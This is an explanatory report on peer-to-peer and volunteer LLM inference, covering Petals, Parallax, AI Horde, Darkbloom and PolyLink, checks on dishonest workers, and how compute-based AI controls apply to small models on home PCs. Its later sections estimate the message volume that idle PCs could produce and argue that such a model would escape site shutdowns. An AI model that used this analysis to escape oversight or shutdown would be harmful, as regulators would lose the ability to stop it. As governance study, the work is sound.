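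*PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which read long texts and often write short replies. A cluster running DeepSeek V4 Pro and handling 80 requests per second, with 64,000 tokens each, would need more than 180 Gbps between sites, but affordable links offer 10 to 100 Gbps. Measured transfers took between 1 and 20 seconds and, for short replies, made up about half of the total waiting time.

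They keep earlier KV caches at the writing site, which can cut the data sent tenfold because about 90% of an agent's input is usually text the model has already processed. For the remaining large transfers, a few GPUs at the reading site start writing the answer while the cache is being sent. The reading site then sends the tokens written so far, which are a tiny amount of data, and the writing site recomputes their part of the cache. Compared with a basic split between sites, this shortened the wait for the first token by about 46% for the slowest tenth of requests.

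A single home user needs far less capacity than a cluster. Wang and colleagues' figures work out to about 290 MB per request, which would take 23 seconds to transfer at 100 Mbps and almost two minutes at 20 Mbps. That delay might be acceptable for one long document, but the home machine would still need enough memory to hold the entire model.

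## What have peer-to-peer inference systems achieved?

Strangers' computers can run a very large model together over the internet, but only at about one or two tokens per second. Researchers showed this with Petals in 2022, and its code hasn't been updated since 2024. Published tests of two later systems, Parallax and PolyLink, used a few dozen machines at most, in data centers and universities. The networks that clearly have users in 2026 send each request to one machine that holds a complete model, rather than splitting the model across several machines.

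### How a Petals session works

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a swarm in which each server holds some of the model's layers on its GPU and clients send it work. A participant can run a server, a client or both.

Participants in the swarm jointly store a directory, called a distributed hash table, that lists which layers each server holds and how fast it runs them. A new server picks consecutive layers where the swarm is slowest, measures its own computing and network speed, and adds itself to the directory. All servers regularly check whether a different arrangement would be much faster, and switch layers if so.

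The client needs no GPU and stores only the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. For BLOOM, it uses 12 GB of ordinary memory, mostly for this table. Before a session, the client pings servers to measure their latency, adds the computing time each one reports, and looks for the fastest chain of servers that covers every layer. Each token then passes along the chain, and the client uses the final result to choose the next token.

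Each server keeps the KV cache for its own layers, so that part of the cache is lost if the server disconnects. The client therefore saves a copy of each server's inputs. If a server disconnects, the client finds another with the same layers and sends it the saved inputs. The replacement runs them through its layers to rebuild the missing cache, and the session continues. For a model the size of GPT-3, the saved inputs for a 2,000-token conversation total about 49 MB per server, which takes about four seconds to send at 100 Mbps.

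In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) tested this recovery method on a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. They split the model into four stages on four GPUs in one computer and made a set share of the transfers between stages fail. The table shows tokens per second for a 1,024-token text.

| Method | No failures | 1 in 10,000 fails | 1 in 1,000 fails | 1 in 100 fails |
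|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again after a failure | 15.5 | 11.8 | 0.48 | not finished in an hour |
| Keep no cache, reprocess the text for every token | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

A text of this length needs about 4,000 transfers. If one in 1,000 fails, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%, so starting again after a failure would almost certainly fail too. The recovery method is somewhat slower when nothing fails, which the researchers attribute to less mature code.

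### How fast Petals was

The usual summary of Petals is that it ran BLOOM-176B at about one step per second, where a step produces one token. The measurements behind it varied with the hardware and the network:

| Set-up | Connection | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 data-center GPUs (A100) | 1,000 Mbps, under 5 ms round trip | 1.71 |
| 3 data-center GPUs (A100) | 100 Mbps, 100 ms round trip | 1.23 |
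| 12 smaller servers, simulated on A100s | 1,000 Mbps, under 5 ms round trip | 1.24 |
| 12 smaller servers, simulated on A100s | 100 Mbps, 100 ms round trip | 0.57 |
| 14 real servers in Europe and North America | 100–1,000 Mbps | 0.83 |

The last row is the most informative because the machines were personal computers and university lab servers on ordinary connections, and four of the machines were behind firewalls. Eight of the 14 GPUs were gaming cards and the other six were workstation cards. At 0.83 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 minutes.

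The developers compared this with offloading, in which one computer keeps the weights in main memory and copies them to its GPU for every token. They calculated that offloading BLOOM would generate only 0.18 tokens per second even with a perfect GPU, so the swarm was 4.6 times as fast. When eight clients used the 12 simulated servers at once over the slow connection, each client slowed by only about 20%.

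The comparison favoured Petals partly because BLOOM uses all its weights for every token. Mistral Large 4, a mixture of experts, uses only 26 GB of its weights per token at 4 bits. Copying that much at the same 32 GB per second would take about 0.8 seconds, not much longer than the 0.54 seconds calculated earlier for a chain of 17 gaming PCs. But few home computers have the 525 GB of main memory this would require.

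### What became of the public swarm

Petals opened to the public, and Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023) explained how anyone could add a GPU to the swarm with two commands. BigScience's *Releases* reported in 2023 that the Petals chatbot ran Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models, at about two tokens per second. According to the project's introduction page, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Petals later offered Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024.

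Development stopped soon afterwards. According to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, the last change to the code was in September 2024. In October 2026, users had bookmarked the software with 10,662 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it had only 292 downloads in a month from the main Python library, some of them probably automated.

The public swarm may still be running despite these figures, since volunteers could be using old versions. But a shrinking swarm can stop working suddenly. Kalavai's *Public Petals Swarm*, instructions for a group that added its members' computers to the swarm, explains that a model is usable only if at least one machine holds each part. Servers can switch to a missing part, but only while the remaining machines together have enough memory for the whole model.

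### Parallax and its scheduler

*PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Petals wastes capacity because each participant makes its own choices, with no plan for the swarm as a whole. The paper's system plans in two phases.

In the first phase, the scheduler decides which GPU holds which layers. It treats each geographic region separately, so that no planned copy of the model spans two regions. Within a region, it wants many complete copies, which lets it serve more users, and few stages per copy, which makes each answer faster. For every possible number of copies, it finds the arrangement with the fewest stages. It then picks the number with the highest score:

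score = copies^α ÷ (computing time + stages per copy × delay per hop)

The exponent α sets how much weight the score gives to extra copies. Suppose computing takes 50 ms per token and each hop takes 30 ms. Three copies with four stages each score higher than two copies with three stages each if α is 1, but lower if α is 0.4. The score favors fewer stages because of the network delays calculated in the previous section. After choosing an arrangement, the scheduler moves layers from slower GPUs to faster ones within each copy, so that no stage holds up the rest.

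The second phase runs for each request. Every GPU publishes its current speed and its delay to other GPUs every one or two seconds, and the scheduler finds the fastest path through all the layers. The path may combine stages from different copies of the model, which steers work away from busy machines. If a GPU leaves and some layers no longer have a host, the first phase runs again. This takes less than 9 ms for 256 GPUs, but loading the new weights then takes much longer.

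Tong and colleagues report an average of 1.58 times the throughput of an earlier system, HexGen. In the best case, throughput was 3.6 times as high, rising from 0.11 to 0.40 requests per second. Latency fell by a factor of 1.66 on average and by up to 3.2.

The researchers ran the paper's tests on seven machines that they set up in several data centers, five with an RTX 5090 and two with an RTX 4090. The average latency between the machines was 10 ms. The paper's abstract describes them as "real volunteer nodes", but none belonged to a volunteer who might switch it off.

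The test model was Qwen3-32B at 8 and 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy would fit on any one of the seven cards, so the same hardware could have run seven independent copies without sending anything between machines. The response times also seem to be in the wrong unit, though the ratios between them may still be right. The paper gives an average of 37.6 ms for one 16-bit test, but an RTX 5090 would need 36 ms just to read the model's weights for a single token.

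Seven of the nine researchers work with Gradient, the company that publishes Parallax, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They compared Parallax only with HexGen, an earlier system by two of the same researchers. The reasoning behind the scheduler is convincing, but these tests don't show how much faster Parallax would be than Petals on home computers.

### Networks running in 2026

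AI Horde is a volunteer network for generating images and text. Darkbloom, which belongs to the company Eigen Labs, pays people for the use of their idle Macs. PolyLink, a research project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, pays in cryptocurrency tokens.

| Network | What owners receive | Splits models? | Known size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Horde | Credits called kudos | No | 38 text workers in February 2026 | Volunteers' GPUs |
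| Darkbloom | Money | No | Unclear | Apple computers |
| PolyLink | Test tokens | Sometimes | 20 or 44 devices | Mostly gaming cards at universities |

AI Horde has by far the longest record. AI Horde's *Our Mission* reports more than 250 million text requests and 170 million images since 2022, with hundreds of thousands of text requests on a typical day. According to CTPwiki's *Stable Horde*, each request goes to one user who shares a GPU and the models stored on it. One user counted 38 workers, which is compatible with the daily volume. At 300,000 text requests a day, each worker would have to complete one every 11 seconds, which is possible if the texts are short.

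Darkbloom is still in public testing. Its *Network stats* describes a public feed that lists each Mac's chip, memory and loaded model, so the network appears to send each request to a Mac that holds a complete model. The sample data include models with 26 and 27 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a well-equipped laptop. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, says that rival private networks also crowdsource their computing power, but not from a "truly consumer base".

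*PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on 20 devices in Hong Kong, mainland China and Japan, although its hardware list adds up to 44. The list includes 31 gaming graphics cards and one MacBook. The payment tokens exist only on a test version of the Ethereum network, so the trial provides little evidence about whether payment would attract device owners.

PolyLink also shows that splitting a model across graphics cards can slow it down. A 14-billion-parameter model generated 56 tokens per second on one RTX 4090, but only 7 when split across two smaller gaming cards. One of those smaller cards had run a 7-billion-parameter model at 87 tokens per second on its own, so slow hardware explains only part of the drop.

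Other token networks, such as Bittensor, Gonka and io.net, may well be larger than any of these. They pay for many kinds of GPUs, so a count of their machines wouldn't show how many consumers take part.

### Checking a stranger's work

The owner of a machine can cheat by running a smaller model than the user asked for, or by returning invented results to collect a payment. Broken hardware has a similar effect. Splitting a model across a chain of machines increases the risk, because one bad machine can spoil the final output. If 1% of machines are dishonest, a chain of 17 has a 16% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁷).

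A cryptographic proof gives the most certainty, since it lets anyone confirm that a machine ran the right model without running it again. One such method, zkLLM, is far too slow for a chat. Liu and colleagues cite figures of 986 seconds to prepare a model with 13 billion parameters and then 803 seconds to prove each answer.

PolyLink uses a cheaper check that looks only at the quality of the answer. Other participants, called validators, score it with a tiny model, and occasionally with a large one. Liu and colleagues tested both on 50 good and 50 bad answers:

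| Check | Bad answers caught | Good answers wrongly flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny model | 66% | 2% | about 10 ms for one answer |
| Large model as judge | 98% | 12% | about $0.00007 for 1,000 tokens |

The dollar figure is based on the $0.07 per million input tokens that Liu and colleagues paid for the judge. Generating 1,000 tokens with Qwen3-32B through an API cost about $0.00045 in 2025, so checking every answer would add roughly 16% to that cost.

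False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. If one answer in 100 is bad, the judge would flag about 12 good answers for every bad one. Averaging many scores for the same machine helps, and PolyLink does this. But a cheat could run a 4-bit model in place of the 16-bit one the customer paid for, and the answers would usually be just as good. Liu and colleagues took their test answers from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the test doesn't show whether either check could detect such a swap.

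PolyLink's payment rule also gives validators a reason to score workers low. With the settings in the paper, a worker with a perfect score gets 70% of the reward and the validators get 30%. If the score drops to 0.5, the worker gets 35% and the validators get 65%. Validators whose scores stray too far from the median lose part of a deposit, but this penalty deters low scoring only if most validators are honest. Liu and colleagues assume in their security analysis that fewer than a third are dishonest, and they concede that this may not hold in practice.

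For Petals, Borzunov and colleagues suggested deposits and spot checks. A server would publish a digital fingerprint of its inputs and outputs, and anyone who repeated the calculation and found a mismatch could claim the server's deposit. Checking 1% of the work would add about 1% to the total computation. For cheating to lose money on average, the deposit would then have to be more than 99 times what a server gains by cheating once.

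Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, so an honest server could fail an exact fingerprint check. TOPLOC and SPEX, two newer methods that Liu and colleagues review, use approximate fingerprints that tolerate small differences. But they need a trusted party to repeat the calculation, and they have trouble distinguishing between versions of a model with similar precision.

### Who can read the prompt

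Borzunov and colleagues warn that whoever runs the servers holding a model's first layers can recover the user's text from the numbers those servers receive. They advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private swarm. Users could also run the first layers on their own machine, as Cunningham did with Mistral 7B, though this takes a lot of memory for a very large model.

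Routing a request to a complete model on one machine means that only that machine's owner could read the text. This doesn't solve the privacy problem, because the machine still has to process the whole text.

Darkbloom encrypts each request before it leaves the user's device and sends it to a Mac whose hardware the network has verified. The company says this hides prompts from the Mac's owner. According to Bankless, the design copies the one Apple uses for its private AI servers. The design is promising because it adds little computing work, but users must trust Apple's hardware and Eigen Labs' software instead of the Mac's owner. It also works only on devices that can prove what software they are running, which excludes many gaming PCs.

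### Machines that disappear

Saving inputs protects a conversation when a server leaves, but only if another server holds the same layers. This can take surprisingly many spare machines.

Take the trillion-parameter model on 17 gaming PCs, and suppose that each PC is free and connected 22.5% of the time, in line with the assumptions used earlier for idle PCs. If r owners hold each of the 17 parts, and they come and go independently, the chance that the model is complete is:

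(1 − 0.775^r)¹⁷

Reaching 99% requires r = 30, or 510 PCs. If every PC could switch to whichever part was missing, about 120 would be enough. Petals lets servers switch, but a server that doesn't already have the new part on a drive has to download 31 GB, which takes 41 minutes at 100 Mbps. The real number would probably be higher, since owners in the same time zone tend to be busy at the same hours.

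A network that sends each request to a machine running a complete model avoids all of this. If that machine drops out, the network sends the request to another one and loses only the work on that answer.

### Paying the owners

Petals has no payment system, and people can use it without contributing anything. Borzunov and colleagues saw that this could leave too few servers, and proposed points that contributors could spend on faster service. AI Horde has such a system, in which workers earn kudos for each finished job, plus a small amount for every ten minutes online, and can spend them on their own requests. Most kudos go unspent, so generosity or interest in the project seems to matter more to these volunteers than the reward.

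Darkbloom offers to pay hardware owners, but the margins are thin. It advertises prices about 50% below typical API providers' prices. For a model like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that would be about $0.07 per million output tokens, based on the 2025 price of a similar model. At $0.20 per kWh, an M4 Max laptop answering one request at a time uses about $0.10 of electricity to generate that many tokens, so its owner would lose money on output tokens even before the network took a share.

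Running the laptop becomes profitable when it serves several requests at once. If four simultaneous requests tripled its output, it could generate 21 million tokens in a day of running constantly. The owner would receive at most $1.47 and pay $0.67 for electricity, a profit of at most $0.80 before any payment for reading prompts. A Mac that worked only at night would earn less, and Darkbloom would need enough customers to keep every machine busy.

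### How adoption compares with the claims

The peer-to-peer inference networks with known sizes have recruited very few of the world's many idle computers. AI Horde has 38 text workers, while Folding@home attracted more than a million devices in 2020. The claims for these networks start from the number of idle machines. Eigen Labs' *Project Darkbloom* points to millions of capable computers that are unused for much of the day, and Tong and colleagues present volunteer computing as a practical and affordable basis for running language models.

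AI Horde's text output is also small by data-center standards. If it completes 300,000 requests a day at 300 tokens each, it generates about 1,040 tokens per second. According to GigaGPU's figures, a single H100 can generate about 3,500 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model. The volunteers may be running larger models or generating longer texts, but a few H100s could still do the same work.

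Splitting large models across computers has found even less use, although it was the original attraction of Petals. The most likely explanation is that small models have improved so much. In 2022, using the best open-weight model at home meant running BLOOM jointly with strangers and waiting more than a second for each token. A good gaming card can now run Qwen3.8-27B by itself, many times faster and with the prompt kept private.

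## Can many small models do the work of one large model?

Many small models can replace a large one when the work splits into separate short jobs, or when a test that is easy to run can pick a correct answer out of many wrong ones. On most other work, extra copies add little because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Long projects are the hardest case, since one uncorrected mistake can ruin everything after it.

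### What repeated attempts can achieve

If a model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 64% chance with 20 attempts and a 99% chance with 100.

This assumes that the model has the same 5% chance of solving every task. Suppose instead that it solves a tenth of the tasks half the time and can't solve the others at all. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 100 attempts at each task would solve only 10% of the tasks. Extra copies don't help with the rest because they all fail for the same reason, such as a missing fact or a misread question.

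Real models fall between these two extremes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, at 128 problems from the MATH mathematics benchmark. The model solved an average problem 27% of the time, so ten independent attempts should have solved 96% of the problems. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

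Adding a different model helps only a little if it fails on the same problems as the first. Google's Gemma-7B and Llama mostly failed on the same problems, and their success rates across problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing them raised the share of problems solved by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if they had failed independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Small models' errors may therefore become more alike as the models improve.

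### Recognising a correct answer

A correct attempt is useful only if someone can tell it apart from the wrong ones. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the source of the attempts that Iyengar reanalysed, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct try each MATH problem 10,000 times. At least one of the first 100 attempts was right for 82.9% of the problems, and at least one of the 10,000 was right for 98.4%. But majority voting will miss a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts. When Brown and colleagues chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

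An automatic test can find it, if the test rarely accepts wrong answers. Suppose the test accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Iyengar shows that with enough attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer levels off at:

limit = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Repeated attempts can make up for a model's weakness only if the test used to check its answers is unusually strict. If a test accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a strong model that is right half the time will have 95% correct answers among those accepted. For a weak model that is right 1% of the time, the share is only 17%, however many attempts it makes, because the wrong answers that pass outnumber the right ones. If the test accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, the weak model's share would rise to 91%.

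Proof checkers come close to this ideal, since they accept a formal proof only if every step is valid. Tests for computer programs also take little computation, but they let more mistakes through. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and 1.5% of those by the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This helps small models somewhat, because crude mistakes are easier to catch.

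Strategy, persuasion and research judgment have no such test. A strategy may take months to succeed or fail, and a failed attempt to persuade someone can make them more wary. Even in mathematics, a perfect proof checker shows only that a result is valid. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves, in a theoretical model, that the checker doesn't help find the valuable results among the trivial ones.

Another language model can act as the judge, but it may share the first model's blind spots. On a set of MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were each marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges. Using nine judgments instead of one changed the success rate on those problems by at most 0.3 points, although it added up to 4.8 points on graduate-level science questions. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which each additional checker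 with shared blind spots removes a smaller fraction of the remaining errors than the one before it, whereas independent checkers would each remove the same fraction.

### Many small attempts against fewer large ones

Early results looked very good for small models. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B the same total amount of computation, so the smaller model could make more attempts at each problem. The 8B model found correct answers to more problems on two sets of mathematics questions and one set of formal proofs, while the 70B model almost always did better on difficult programming contest problems. Only the proofs and programs came with automatic tests, so a user would not have known which attempt to trust on the mathematics questions.

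They also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on a set of real software problems, allowing up to 250 attempts at each. It solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. However, the model has 236 billion parameters, too many to fit on a gaming card.

Iyengar's 2026 analysis of the same Llama models accounts for imperfect tests, and its results are less favourable to the small model. One attempt by the 70B model took as much computing as 8 to 11 attempts by the 8B model. On the programming contests, always using the strongest model scored within one point of the best possible way of dividing the available computing. On MATH, the small model was clearly better when there wasn't enough computing for even one attempt by the large model, but when there was plenty, the large model was close to the best choice there too. Someone whose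 hardware can't hold a large model can't run even one attempt with it, so repeated attempts with a small model are useful to them.

### Voting, debate and mixed teams

Averaging should work best on numerical estimates, where one copy's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on 529 estimation questions with 15 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, most of them under 15 billion. Teams of thirty copies had a typical error only 1.7% smaller than that of a single copy. The error would have fallen by 74 to 79% if the copies' answers had scattered evenly around the truth.

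The reason is that all the copies missed the true value of a given question by nearly the same amount. This shared part made up 91% of the variation in error. If ρ is that share, a team of N copies is worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Answers from copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies provide about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty different models would provide about as much as 1.7.

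Discussion didn't help much either. When five copies saw each other's answers and revised their own twice, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the total gain over one copy was 2.1%, for fifteen times the compute. Agreement among small models is therefore poor evidence that they are right. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and found that groups of some of these models confidently agree on false claims.

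Mixing models did somewhat better. A team of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of each. But Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

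On this evidence, an owner of many devices would usually do better to run the best model that fits on all of them than to run a mix of different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off reasoning and gave the models no sources to consult, so the results could underestimate how well today's small models work as agents with web access.

### Dividing one task among agents

Agents can also take different parts of a task, which avoids having thirty copies repeat one mistake. Unlike the parts of a split model, agents exchange only finished text, a few kilobytes at a time, so home internet connections are fast enough.

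Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. These researchers, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report very different results depending on the task:

| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research | +81% | +57% |
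| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Everyday office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing real software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial research, one agent could study regulatory filings while others followed different leads. In Minecraft, each action depended on the previous one, so the agents had no useful work to hand over and spent their effort on messages. Kim and colleagues used commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so their comparison shows which work divides well but not whether small models can replace large ones.

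The reported gains may also be overstated. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) objects that the budgets were only loosely matched, since the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the team with a coordinator averaged 27.7. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, with equal reasoning budgets, one agent did at least as well as a team on questions that require linking several facts.

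Training can improve delegation. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a model scored 59% on a hard web research test without helper agents and 58% when it could send them out. After the researchers trained it to delegate, it scored 66.5% without helpers and 73.5% with them.

Larger teams bring diminishing returns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams of agents build applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination became more of a burden. Bigger groups can still be worthwhile when speed matters more than token use. On a problem in theoretical physics, the groups of 18 and 48 agents in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) eventually got better results than isolated agents, and in less time, but did worse when compared at the same number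 of tokens. That trade-off could suit someone with access to many idle devices.

### Why long tasks are different

As in the earlier 100-step example, an agent that completes each step correctly with probability r and can't undo a mistake completes n steps with probability rⁿ. Over 500 steps:

- with r = 0.99, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%
- with r = 0.999, it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%

Someone would need about 140 copies of the less reliable agent, each trying the whole task independently, to match one attempt by the more reliable agent. They would also need a way to recognise which copy succeeded.

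*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the formula as a useful baseline but finds that agents tend either to do fine or to fail badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how reliability changes over the course of a task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of those with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

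Larger models lasted longer, and voting among several attempts by a smaller model didn't produce the same improvement. Models also made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models didn't have this problem.

Error correction can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task. If a check catches 90% of mistakes and the agent retries those steps, an agent with r = 0.99 performs like one with r = 0.999, and its chance of finishing 500 steps rises from 0.7% to about 61%. Retrying adds little work, because only about one step in a hundred needs repeating. In software, running the tests after every change can serve as the check.

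Where there is no such check, copies can vote on each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept asking a model for the next step until one answer led every other by k votes. In the simplest case, with one competing wrong answer, the step is then correct with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − r) ÷ r)^k)

For r = 0.99, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of completing 500 steps to 95%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.95%. This takes only about two or three answers per step.

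Meyerson and colleagues used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini made all of them correctly when each move needed a three-vote lead. The researchers calculated that gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a gaming graphics card, would have been the cheapest model for the job.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt contained the full strategy, every step was tiny, and the model's mistakes were close to random. In two runs on 10,000 sample steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. Voting fails when the model repeats the same errors. If an agent's 1% error rate came from five steps out of 500 that it always got wrong, voting would select the wrong answer on those steps every time and the task would never succeed. Meyerson and colleagues did find a few steps that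 were much harder than the rest, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. They reduced such errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted.

Adding devices can't speed up a chain of steps in which each step needs the previous result. At ten seconds per step, a million steps would take about four months, no matter how many machines voted on each one.

### What a large population of small models could do

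How useful many small models would be for a job depends largely on how well the job divides into parts and how easily someone can recognise success. This is a judgment based on the experiments above, none of which tested mass messaging or scanning.

| Work | How well it divides | How to recognise success | What more small models add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to many people | Almost completely | Each person's reply | More output with every device |
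| Scanning files or programs for flaws | Almost completely | Reproducing the flaw | More ground covered, and more false alarms |
| Finding a formal proof | Attempts can run side by side | A proof checker | More proofs, with diminishing returns |
| Researching many companies | Well, with a coordinator | Comparing sources | A moderate gain |
| One long project | Poorly | Often only at the end | Little, unless each step has a check |
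| Strategy or research direction | Poorly | Slowly, if at all | Very little |

Many copies of a small model can write messages in very large volumes. The 160,000 copies of K2 Horizon 7B that a million gaming PCs could run would write about 32,000 200-token messages per second, or 2.8 billion a day. The sender would run out of accounts, addresses and ways past spam filters long before running out of capacity to write messages. This calculation doesn't measure whether the messages would persuade anyone.

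Scanning files for flaws can be split across devices just as well, but the results have to be checked. Suppose one file in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and a small model finds 80% of the flaws while wrongly flagging 1% of sound files. In a million files, it would find 80 real flaws and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A program could sort these results by trying to reproduce each flaw. If people had to do it, the number of experts would limit the work, and adding devices would increase the backlog.

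Many small models working together are least capable at planning a long project, but a person or a single large model could write the plan. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that small models could handle 40 to 70% of the calls that three agent systems make to large models, mostly for narrow, repetitive steps. An operator would still need a large model for the other 30 to 60%, either from a provider or running on hardware that few households own.

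## Which controls on AI depend on large, concentrated computers?

Most of the controls that governments use or have proposed depend on large, concentrated computers. Training thresholds, export controls, checks on cloud customers and shutdown orders all rely on AI needing many specialised chips in a few places that an authority can find. They do almost nothing to control a small model that someone has already downloaded to a gaming PC. These controls can still affect which small models appear next, because developers need large clusters to train good ones.

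### Why computing power is governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard account. They argue that AI hardware has four properties that make it easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models:

- It is detectable. A large AI data center covers as much ground as several football fields and can draw tens of megawatts.
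- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one is.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips, with machines that only one other company, ASML, produces.

They rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. The excludability rating covers both closed and open models, and an open-weight model must be less excludable than that.

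Sastry and colleagues' first safeguard against abuse of these controls is to exclude small-scale computing, including home computers, mainly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. They estimate that in 2022 data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could regulate them while leaving almost everyone's own devices alone. But this exclusion leaves what they call "ungovernable" compute, which becomes more capable every year.

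### What each instrument needs

| Instrument | What it needs | Effect on a small model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Measurable training, and danger that rises with its scale | None if training stayed under the threshold |
| Export controls | Few chip makers, and buyers they can refuse | Limits sales of top gaming cards in some countries |
| Cloud customer checks | Users who rent their chips | None, because the user owns the machine |
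| Register of AI chips | Few chip makers, and chips that inspectors can count | None unless it includes gaming cards |
| Shutting down a site | A known place with many chips | Stops one copy |

The best-known training threshold is in the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce the risks. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 27 billion parameters would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold, and a model with 7 billion would need about 240 trillion. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. Small models can therefore become much better without reaching the threshold.

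The Act also allows regulators to classify a model that is below the threshold after a scientific panel issues a warning. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) points out that without such a warning, the developer decides whether the model is safe to release, and no commonly accepted standard exists for that decision.

Checks on cloud customers work because the provider controls the machines. A 2023 US executive order called for providers to identify foreign customers who rented enough computing to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting that much would cost at least $100 million, far more than any individual could afford. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

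Shutting down an AI system also depends on its running on concentrated computers. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator could ask a cloud provider to turn off a dangerous system, much as authorities take down servers that host illegal drug markets. If the same model were running on a million gaming PCs, the regulator would need all of their owners to cooperate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a national security policy that relies on similar controls. Its nonproliferation policy aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and hostile states. Governments would track high-end AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, developers would protect their model weights from theft, and technical safeguards would make the models harder to misuse. Tracking chips and guarding weights are sensible ways to protect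 a closed frontier model, but neither would stop someone from running a published model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

### Gaming cards under US export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries but is more lenient about gaming graphics cards. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, studied whether Chinese organisations could get around the controls by stockpiling these cards.

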